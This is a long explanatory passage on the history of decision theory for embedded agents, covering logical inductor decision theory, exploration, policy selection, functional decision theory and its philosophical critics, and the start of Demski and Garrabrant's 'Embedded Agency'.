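All these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. There is no computable bound on how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions, so an agent that uses it needs a separate decision theory.

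### The obvious agent

The simplest such theory is EDT with an inductor's prices as its probabilities, or logical inductor decision theory. Because the guarantees apply to sequences, the agent faces a new version of its problem every day. In the five-and-ten problem, let the utility on day n be one-tenth of the value of the bill, so that the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. Writing Eₙ for expected value according to the prices on day n, the agent is

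```
def A(n):
    if E_n(U(n) | A(n) = 5) > E_n(U(n) | A(n) = 10): return 5
    return 10
```

The conditional expectations come from ratios of prices, Pₙ(X | Y) = Pₙ(X & Y) / Pₙ(Y). If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the ratio for taking the ten is 0/0, as in ordinary EDT.

Garrabrant and colleagues fill this gap with a convention that gives every sentence a conditional probability of 1 when the condition has price zero. They suggest the principle of explosion as a justification. Under their definition of expected value, an action with price zero would get the highest possible utility, whatever its merits. This would work like the chicken rule, but it does not help with prices slightly above zero.

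Suppose the price of "A takes the ten" is 0.0001. The price of "A takes the ten and gets utility 1" could then be 0.0001 or zero. These prices differ by only 0.0001, but the first makes the conditional probability of getting utility 1 equal to 1, and the second makes it 0. When PA proves that two sentences are equivalent, the criterion forces the difference between their prices to shrink, because traders profit from differences. If both prices approach zero, their difference shrinks anyway, and their ratio can be anything.

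*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) builds a counterexample from this gap. In it, one trader in a logical inductor starts with most of the money and trades conditional contracts, which are bets that return the stake if their condition turns out false. The trader uses its money to hold the expected utility of taking the five at about 0.5 and that of taking the ten at about 0.

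The agent compares the two estimates and takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were accurate, and those about the ten are void because the agent didn't take the ten. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same every day. No other trader has enough money to move the estimates much. The agent takes the five forever, even though the prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable" and regards the spurious proofs of earlier agents as another form of it. If a false estimate of an action stops the agent from taking that action, the estimate survives, because nobody can make money by correcting it.

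Slepnev commented that a proof-based agent with a halting oracle solves this problem even without an explicit chicken rule, so the fault seemed to lie in the approximation. Sam Eisenstat, who worked with Garrabrant's group on these problems, agreed that the example has a simple fix. The inductor could give probability 1 to everything already proved and keep its prices consistent with Boolean logic. Its prices would then reflect the proof that taking the ten yields 1. But inductors are meant for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and must generalize from experience.

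Another reader asked whether the rich trader was typical of how such agents fail. Eisenstat answered that inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so researchers often consider something like a worst case instead. Garrabrant's construction therefore shows that the criterion allows this failure, but it doesn't show that most inductors would produce it.

### Exploration

If false estimates survive because the agent never tests them, it could test every action now and then. In ε-exploration, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small number ε:

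```
def A(n):
    if P_n(A(n) = 5) < ε: return 5
    if P_n(A(n) = 10) < ε: return 10
    if E_n(U(n) | A(n) = 5) > E_n(U(n) | A(n) = 10): return 5
    return 10
```

This is the chicken rule with a low price in place of a proof. The agent tosses no coin, but its exploration looks random to the traders, for the same reason that they can't predict the sentence about 80 cents. Let ε be 1%, and suppose the rich trader has so far kept the agent on the five:

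1. If the price of "A takes the ten" is below one cent, the agent takes the ten, and anyone who bought the share makes about 99 cents.
2. If the price is clearly above one cent, the agent takes the five, and anyone who sold the share makes a profit.
3. The price therefore settles so close to one cent that traders can't work out which side it will be on, and the agent takes the ten on about 1% of days.
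4. On those days the contracts about the ten are no longer void. The agent gets utility 1, and the rich trader, who bet on 0, has to pay.
5. The trader eventually runs out of money. The estimate for the ten rises to 1, and the agent begins to take the ten by choice.

From then on, the agent takes the five only when it explores. In Garrabrant's result, it converges to taking the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

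Exploration sometimes makes the agent take actions it has good reason to avoid. If one of its options is fatal and it explores that option on a random 1% of days, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 days. Lowering ε reduces the danger but makes the agent slower to discover its mistakes.

Garrabrant considered another cost more serious. An agent can take an action because it expects the action to be best or because its exploration rule fired, and the two cases can differ in how predictable the action is. He illustrates this with a new utility function:

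Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one for being expected to take the five. This is close to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. With ε at 1%, the utilities are as follows:

| Price of "A takes the five" | Agent takes the five | Agent takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99 cents (it usually takes the five) | 0.104 | 0.109 |
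| 1 cent (it usually takes the ten) | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets about 0.104 a day, and one that usually takes the ten gets about 0.011. Exploration can't reveal this difference because the traders don't foresee which days the agent will explore, so the price is the same whichever bill it takes on those days. The ten looks better by 0.005 in both rows, so the agent learns to take it and loses most of the reward.

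Cooperation breaks down in the same way. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to copy its move, and both begin by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent fails to predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up with 1. Slepnev had raised a similar worry in 2011 about copies that occasionally move at random. Exploration gives the agent data about actions it wouldn't normally take, but it does so by breaking the link between the agent's choice and the prediction, much as CDT does when it cuts the arrows into an action.

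### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also lose this link by thinking for too long. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent works out the prediction and then takes both boxes, as did the proof-based agent that ran its predictor's code. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists Slepnev's post first among the posts on the problem.

For proof-based agents, the problem requires a predictor with less computing power than the agent but a stronger formal theory. The predictor can then prove what the agent will do, and the agent can run the predictor. With logical inductors, the agent and predictor only need different amounts of time, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger theories. The agent acts on the prices of day n, while the predictor uses those of an earlier day g(n).

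Suppose the predictor puts q million dollars in the opaque box, where q is the probability it assigns to one-boxing. By day n the agent has worked out q, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed, as a CDT agent would, and takes both boxes. Exploration aside, it does this every day. The predictor's inductor learns the pattern, so q goes to zero and the agent ends up with $1,000 a day.

Another agent stops thinking on day f(n), long before g(n), and commits to whatever looks best at that point. It doesn't yet know q, but it knows that the predictor will have time to repeat its short calculation, so it expects q to be high if it one-boxes and low if it doesn't. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

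The longer calculation contained no mistakes and produced only accurate beliefs. It cost the agent $999,000 because, once the agent had calculated the prediction, it treated it as a known number instead of something that varied with its choice. Nesov had suggested early on that the agent might decide quickly, using only a small part of its resources, so that the predictor would have a chance to understand it. This was the right behavior, but it still needed a general rule.

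In the counterfactual mugging, UDT pays because it chooses its policy before taking account of how the coin landed. Here the agent has to do the same with a result it computed itself. An agent is logically updateless about a computation if it chooses its policy using beliefs that don't yet include the result, and then uses the result only as the policy directs.

Dai's theory started from a single prior. A bounded reasoner instead has a series of belief states, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each the product of more thought than the one before, and none of them is marked as the prior. The probabilities in the first few are nearly arbitrary, so the agent can't just use P₁. It has to choose its policy using a later state, and it isn't clear which.

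### A bit the predictor can't see

Garrabrant's other obstacle shows that a more powerful predictor doesn't remove the need for updatelessness. On each day there is a random bit b, either 0 or 1, which the agent knows and the predictor does not. In every other respect the predictor is far stronger than the agent, and can even foresee when it will explore. The agent again chooses between the five and the ten, and its utility is

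Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · b · Q) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the five when b = 0. The bit matters because the large reward is available only when b = 1, but depends on what the agent would have done had b been 0.

If the agent always takes the ten, it gets 0.010. If it takes the ten when b = 1 and the five when b = 0, it gets 0.110 half the time and 0.005 the other half, for an average of 0.0575. The agent still learns to take the ten every time, because when b = 1 it can't affect what it would have done with b = 0, and when b = 0 the prediction is worth nothing to it.

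Garrabrant argues that people meet this kind of problem all the time, though the set-up looks contrived. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing hurts her socially, because if she refused only when she had a secret, her refusal would show that she had one. Poker players face the same issue with weak and strong hands. The problem also affects whether an agent would keep its decision theory. Before learning b, the agent might want to commit to taking the five when b = 0, so it would rewrite itself if it could.

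An ordinary Bayesian agent could return to its prior over b and choose a policy, but Garrabrant explains that a logical inductor has no such prior to return to. *Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to supply one by recasting logical induction as a sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of bits. The aim was to build a logically updateless version of Dai's theory. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* then splits the agent into a part that outputs logical facts and a part that chooses a policy. The result was updateless only about which logical theory was true, but an agent that can calculate a digit of π needs to be updateless about the calculation.

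### Choosing the policy early

A cruder method works in more cases. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes that an agent run its inductor briefly, choose a policy, then run the inductor for much longer and use the policy to decide what to do with the results. It calls this a "hackish version of logical updatelessness". In December 2017, Demski developed the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017).

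Let m = f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. On day n the agent

1. finds the policy p with the highest expected utility Eₘ(U | policy = p), according to the prices of day m;
2. usually adopts that policy, but occasionally explores by adopting a random one;
3. applies the policy to the prices Pₙ and takes the action it specifies.

If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using the prices from about day 20. Those prices may not cover sentences long enough to mention day 1,000,000. The agent therefore estimates how well a policy does on a typical day x with f(x) = m, and leaves the details of day n to the policy.

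The list of available policies also has to grow slowly. If the agent added policies too fast, most of its estimates would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one it had overrated. Slower growth gives traders time to profit from betting against the top-rated policies, which corrects the bias.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns to take the ten because it explores. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it takes one box if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). Demski also considers a predictor that fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. The best policy is then to one-box with a probability just above 95%, which still earns the million every time and an extra $1,000 nearly 5% of the time.

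In one version of the counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a logical coin, such as the parity of a digit of π. The agent agrees to pay if the digit is too hard to compute by day f(n), because paying then still looks like the better policy. In evidential blackmail, the agent adopts a policy of refusing to pay, because a disaster is equally likely under either policy.

In another of Demski's cases, an agent's creator reads its code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If its axioms already describe it as existing, no choice of f makes it choose its policy early enough.

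Demski nevertheless calls the method a "dirty trick". It doesn't solve Troll Bridge, a problem in which a proof about the agent's own exploration keeps it from crossing a safe bridge. It also offers no guidance on choosing f, though every success depends on that choice. With a slower-growing f, the agent is still uncertain about more coins when it chooses its policy, so it pays in more versions of the mugging. But its beliefs at that point are cruder, and it takes longer to learn good policies. Demski describes this as a real trade-off, since an agent that treats easier calculations as uncertain also has to take stranger possibilities seriously.

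Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings and similar cases at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski answered that the agent's earliest beliefs aren't good enough to recognize such cases. Armstrong also suggested that the agent commit to ignoring the coin. That works for the mugging, but an agent may want to respond to a piece of information in some ways and not in others, so Demski has it choose a whole policy.

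Richard Ngo proposed using an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use stage f(n). This adds a level of choice, but the designer still has to pick the earliest stage. A commenter on the post suggested following human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. The commenter warned that an AI ignoring too much of what it knows might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one using too much might miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

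It is also unclear whether such an agent would keep its own design. Demski expected that some version of this could be proved, since a policy could often imitate another policy instead of being replaced by it. But the agent fixes its policy early, and he would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming to disagree with its earlier self. *Understanding Trust* (2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT would preserve their own properties over time.

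Policy selection uses only ordinary conditional probability, with no special theory of counterfactuals. Demski defends this by arguing that an agent inside a decision problem has no function from actions to outcomes to discover, but can recover something similar by going back to a stage when it didn't yet know what it would do. Each stage gives a different function from policies to outcomes. Demski thinks none is the correct one, although some come close to what people mean when they ask what would have happened.

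## 2017: functional decision theory

MIRI's researchers presented this work to philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT). Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* at a workshop in Seattle that May, and the *Journal of Philosophy* later published a revised version of the paper (Levinstein and Soares 2020). Yudkowsky and Soares released a longer account of FDT in October 2017.

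MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) explains that an FDT agent considers every place where its decision algorithm runs and picks the output whose combined effects are best. This rule combines timeless decision theory's idea of setting the result of a computation with Dai's idea of not updating on observations. The argument for the rule had changed more than the rule itself. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a definition of the best action available to any agent. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that FDT agents get more of what they want than EDT or CDT agents, and they leave the theory of logical counterfactuals for later.

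### Dependence without causation

Yudkowsky and Soares return to Yudkowsky's example of two distant calculators that agree because they are doing the same sum. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function.

If a scribe in Paris writes down one calculator's answer, her note depends on the calculator causally. It also depends on the calculator subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the answer had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, their colors are merely correlated, because the other calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

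Two calculators would give matching answers even if humans and aliens had built them independently, so the match doesn't require a common cause, such as the history that any two calculators on Earth share.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like a second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. A lesion that causes cancer doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so its correlation with a choice is more like the matching colors. When a CDT agent imagines acting differently, it holds fixed whatever its act doesn't cause, whereas an FDT agent imagines its decision function returning something else and holds fixed whatever doesn't subjunctively depend on that function.

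### Three formulas and a graph

Let P be the agent's probabilities, x its observations, V the utility of the outcome and E an expected value. The three theories choose the action a that maximizes the following:

```
EDT(P, x):     E( V | Obs = x, Act = a )
CDT(P, G, x):  E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x )
FDT(P, G, x):  E( V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) )
```

Here "do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node in a graph, and CDT's graph G shows what causes what. FDT's graph also has nodes for the results of computations, with arrows to whatever depends on them. The expression in quotation marks in the third formula names one such node, which stands for the output of the calculation the agent is now doing. Quining lets the agent refer to that output before knowing what it is.

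In Newcomb's problem, this node has arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction, which determines whether the box is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting the node to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. But an FDT agent can calculate these values even if it is certain what it will do, because setting the node doesn't require dividing by the probability of an action it won't take.

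Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent should leave the extra $1,000 even if it is nearly sure that it one-boxes, and therefore nearly sure that the opaque box is full. For it to take both boxes, its decision function would have to return "both boxes", and in that case the opaque box would probably be empty.

The graph also keeps spurious proofs out of the five-and-ten problem. If the graph shows that taking the ten yields 10, the agent doesn't search for a proof of what taking the ten yields, so it can't find a misleading one. But this protection depends on the graph being right. If the graph wrongly showed that taking the ten yields nothing, the agent would take the five and might never discover the mistake.

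Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that could update P to a scenario in which any given logical sentence is true. They don't know how to define one, so they require the graph as an input. Soares and Fallenstein had already objected in 2015 that this kind of graph only records what its author has decided. FDT keeps the graph and drops the search for proofs, so Yudkowsky and Soares can compare theories on many dilemmas without first explaining how to derive the graph's arrows.

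They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Pearl had explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had explained how to infer other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. But mathematicians don't know whether such a conjecture is true, so the comparison helps less when an agent already knows its output and must suppose something it knows is impossible.

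### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so showing what FDT adds requires a different case, one adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. Being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

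Once in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it has nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe. If these agents can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them behind. If she is equally reliable with honest and dishonest agents, an agent that would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one that wouldn't pay loses $990,000.

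An FDT agent pays the driver because of how its formula treats observations. EDT and CDT condition on the observation x, so they no longer consider the possibility of being left in the desert. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the node. When the agent sees the city, it sets the output of its function for that observation, and this output also affects whether the driver picks the agent up. Soares and Yudkowsky say they prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as Dai's revised theory does, but use single actions for simplicity.

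The hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, the formula gives an expected payoff of $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it.

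Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases depend too much on the story to be trusted. A two-boxer could reply that gratitude for the driver's help explains the difference.

### The smoking lesion

In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it, and smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If smokers have the lesion and non-smokers don't, an EDT agent makes the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem. The expected value is $990,000 for not smoking and $11,000 for smoking, so the agent doesn't smoke.

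In the smoking lesion problem, a CDT agent smokes, by the same reasoning it uses in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent needs different graphs for the two problems, because the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on its decision function and the cancer doesn't. It therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had argued no rational agent could consistently choose.

The graph for the smoking lesion problem is awkward to draw because the lesion affects the agent's preferences, which FDT's calculation takes as an input. People with and without the lesion therefore run different decision functions. The agent can't know which function it runs, or it would know whether it has the lesion. If p is the probability that it has the lesion, smoking is better by $1,000 × p.

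Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion problem is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem and instead use evidential blackmail, which an EDT agent gets wrong even if it knows its own preferences.

### Death in Damascus

The main case against CDT comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to meet him. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the agent values its life at $1,000 and can flee for $1. Death, a perfect predictor, chose yesterday which city to wait in.

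Let p be the agent's probability that it stays, which is also its probability that Death will be in Damascus. Because a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, it values staying at 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing at 1,000p − 1. If it is 90% sure it will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899, so it wants to flee. But as it becomes more confident it will flee, staying starts to look better.

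The philosopher James Joyce proposed that the agent keep adjusting its beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens at p = 0.5005. The agent may then choose either. If it chooses at random with these odds, it pays for the journey almost half the time, although it knows it will die wherever it goes. In FDT's graph, Death's location depends on the decision function, so an FDT agent sees that fleeing would cost it a dollar without saving its life, and it stays.

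Arif Ahmed's version makes the mistake worse. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a coin whose result Death can't predict. Using the coin to choose a city gives the agent a 50% chance of survival. A CDT agent values the coin at 499. But whatever it believes about Death's location, it values at least one of staying and fleeing at 500 or more, so it declines the coin and dies. An FDT agent values the coin at 499 and both staying and fleeing at 0, so it buys the coin.

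In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) suggests how a defender of CDT might answer. If staying and fleeing look equally good, the agent needs a tiebreaker. Death can predict any deterministic method, so CDT may recommend paying for the coin instead.

Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might buy the coin, and offer a case that doesn't depend on how CDT handles ties. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies on Olympus gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

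| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

In every column, both other choices beat Olympus, so standard versions of CDT rule it out and the agent gets 0. But since Death is always wherever the agent goes, only the values on the diagonal can occur. The highest of these is 500, for Olympus, so an FDT agent goes there.

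EDT also gives the right answer in all these cases, but it does badly in evidential blackmail and the hitchhiker problem. The argument for FDT therefore depends on the whole set of dilemmas.

### Is success the right test?

Yudkowsky and Soares say they believe FDT mainly because it succeeds in getting utility. They reject the two-boxer's dominance argument that taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box contains. Applying dominance requires deciding what stays fixed when the act changes, so each theory has its own version of dominance. Under FDT's version, taking both boxes isn't dominant, because the prediction changes with the choice.

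Greene shows that counting utility involves a similar choice, so it is less neutral than it may seem. If an experiment varied the agent's act and held fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxers would get $1,000 more. If it varied the agent's decision theory instead, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing would usually get the million and the others would usually get $1,000. Both sides can accept both results. Greene prefers to test theories because he finds it odd to regard an agent's rationality as a handicap once we remove differences in ability, knowledge and luck. He says that someone who thinks rationality concerns acts should simply accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer.

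Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) contains the best-known objections to FDT. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper, and he later published parts of his report. In one of his examples, you can pay a blackmailer $1 to prevent a secret from ruining you. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and nothing you choose now can change that.

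Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of conclusion. In their version, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of agents that would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, while payers lose $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even when it has the letter and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

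One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that an FDT agent could never receive the letter if the predictor were perfect. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible. Another defender replied that the agent reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version that the blackmailer is considering, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz is sure that he is real and that refusing can't make him hypothetical. The defender's reply makes more sense if the blackmailer runs a simulation, as in Treutlein's treatment of evidential blackmail.

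Schwarz grants that FDT agents might do better over a lifetime, so a designer might have reason to build one. But he would build a CDT agent with different values. An agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one with enough pride will refuse blackmail. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he says practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such situations to become common among AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

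Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse than CDT agents. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT tells you to have them. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. But a CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably not have been born, so which agent does better depends on whether we change the father's theory along with the agent's.

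The same ambiguity affects the main claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. They know of no "fair" dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival, where "fair" means roughly that the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that dilemma. In a footnote, they consider a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. FDT always loses this game, while other theories may win. They consider the game unfair and suggest comparing FDT's result in it with CDT's result in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent. However, they have no general way to construct such pairs of games.

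This is essentially one of the evil problems that Fallenstein had studied in modal UDT. It meets her precise condition for fairness, because everyone who takes the same action gets the same outcome. So excluding it requires another definition of fairness, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't have. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the payoff also depends on the box's contents, which the agent doesn't control.

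### Who draws the arrows?

The standard dilemmas make it fairly clear which arrows FDT's graph should have, but some cases in *Cheating Death in Damascus* don't. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed FDT agent should then take both boxes, because the prediction doesn't depend on its decision function. The predictor might be just as accurate as in the usual problem, so her accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the graph should have an arrow from the decision function to the prediction.

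Joyce's murder lesion problem is harder. You can shoot a tyrant, which is worth 10 if you hit him and −30 if you miss. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. So two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion.

Levinstein and Soares rule out an arrow from the lesion to the output of the FDT agent's decision function, because a lesion can't change the result of a mathematical function. It must affect the act by some other route. In one version they consider, people with either condition sometimes shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends. When FDT controls the act, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT recommends it.

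They admit that other versions of the story have other correct answers. They also accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attribute this to factors an FDT agent can't control. Defenders of CDT similarly say that an agent can't control what is in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a more basic doubt in 2019. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. It computes the same function as ours if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but a different one if they use it as we do. MacAskill argues that the physical process doesn't determine which function the calculator computes, so there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

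One answer is that the two functions don't need to be identical. If the foreign display always shows the negative of ours, you can predict either display from the other, whatever the signs mean. This deals with the relabeling but not with the eye-color predictor, whose forecasts also match what people do. The agent still has to know which matches would still hold if its function returned something else.

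MacAskill also gave a more extreme version of the transparent boxes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. FDT recommends taking the left box, since agents who would do so almost never find a bomb in it.

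MacAskill relies on the principle that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the better one. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $2 or losing $1, with a partner who pays only if she predicts that you would pay after losing. Once you have lost, paying means a certain loss of $1, so the principle tells you not to pay. She predicts this and never pays you either. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average, which an agent following the principle misses. MacAskill's example is still persuasive to anyone who judges the act alone.

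### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares say too little about how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked that way, every action would lead to every outcome. He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent, since the agent would still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute. And if an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem, it is unclear whether FDT's answers in other problems stay the same. If they don't, the agent might choose an act because of what a different act would bring in a different problem.

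Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a way for an agent to avoid imagining that its decision function behaves differently than it does. The agent could ask what would happen if it used a different function, and then imitate the best one. They objected that a predictor studies the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine what she would predict if that function behaved differently.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks this route works in most cases. The phrase "my decision algorithm returns 'one box'" can refer to one particular function, which could not have returned anything else. It can also refer to whatever algorithm the agent has. The supposition is possible on this second reading because the agent could have had a different algorithm, and a reliable predictor would then have studied that one. Kocurek thinks this reading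 works for people, who rarely know what function describes their decisions. It works less well for a distant twin, because supposing that one agent had a different algorithm doesn't by itself change the twin's.

An artificial agent that has read its own source code may be certain which function it runs, and Kocurek accepts that such an agent may need real counterpossibles. He answers Schwarz's worry about coherence by separating the agent's language from the theorist's. When the agent supposes "A and not A", it can interpret "not" unusually, while the theorist describing its beliefs uses "not" in the ordinary sense. The agent's probabilities can then obey the usual rules.

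This leaves open which interpretations an agent should consider, and Kocurek says the answer depends on context. He suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations. But an agent that learns its graph from results gets no evidence about the actions it avoids, which is the obstacle Garrabrant had found with logical inductors.

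## 2018: decision theory in "Embedded Agency"

Functional decision theory needs a graph in which one node stands for the agent's decision, but Yudkowsky and Soares left open where that graph comes from. A year later, in *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant asked the more basic question of how an agent that is part of the world could separate its decision from the rest of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant released "Embedded Agency" in 2018 as a series of hand-drawn posts, with a longer text on MIRI's blog. *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) came out on 31 October. A lightly rewritten paper followed in early 2019, and in August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised every version. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists exploration and Newcomblike problems among the topics with new discussions, so some of the best-known passages were written two years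 after the rest.

Most of the problems were already on MIRI's agenda, and in a comment under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant called the series a "refactoring" of it. MIRI had previously presented the problems as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. The series presented them as parts of one mystery: how an agent can work at all inside the world it acts on. Decision theory is one part, alongside how such an agent models a world bigger than itself, builds successors it can trust, and keeps its own components from working against it.

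### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every program q that could be producing its observations and rewards, and weights each one by 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose its later actions in the same way. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so it can't appear in any of its own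 hypotheses.

Emmy lives in the world she acts on, with no screen or controller separating her from it. She is smaller than the world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can reason about and change herself. Alexei can compare what different button presses would do, but Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is another fact about her world. Demski and Garrabrant say it isn't clear what it means for her to choose the best action.

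Emmy is much smaller than the world, which adds to the difficulty because the world can contain copies of her. If a second robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, whether Emmy controls one robot or two depends on whether she counts the second as part of herself.

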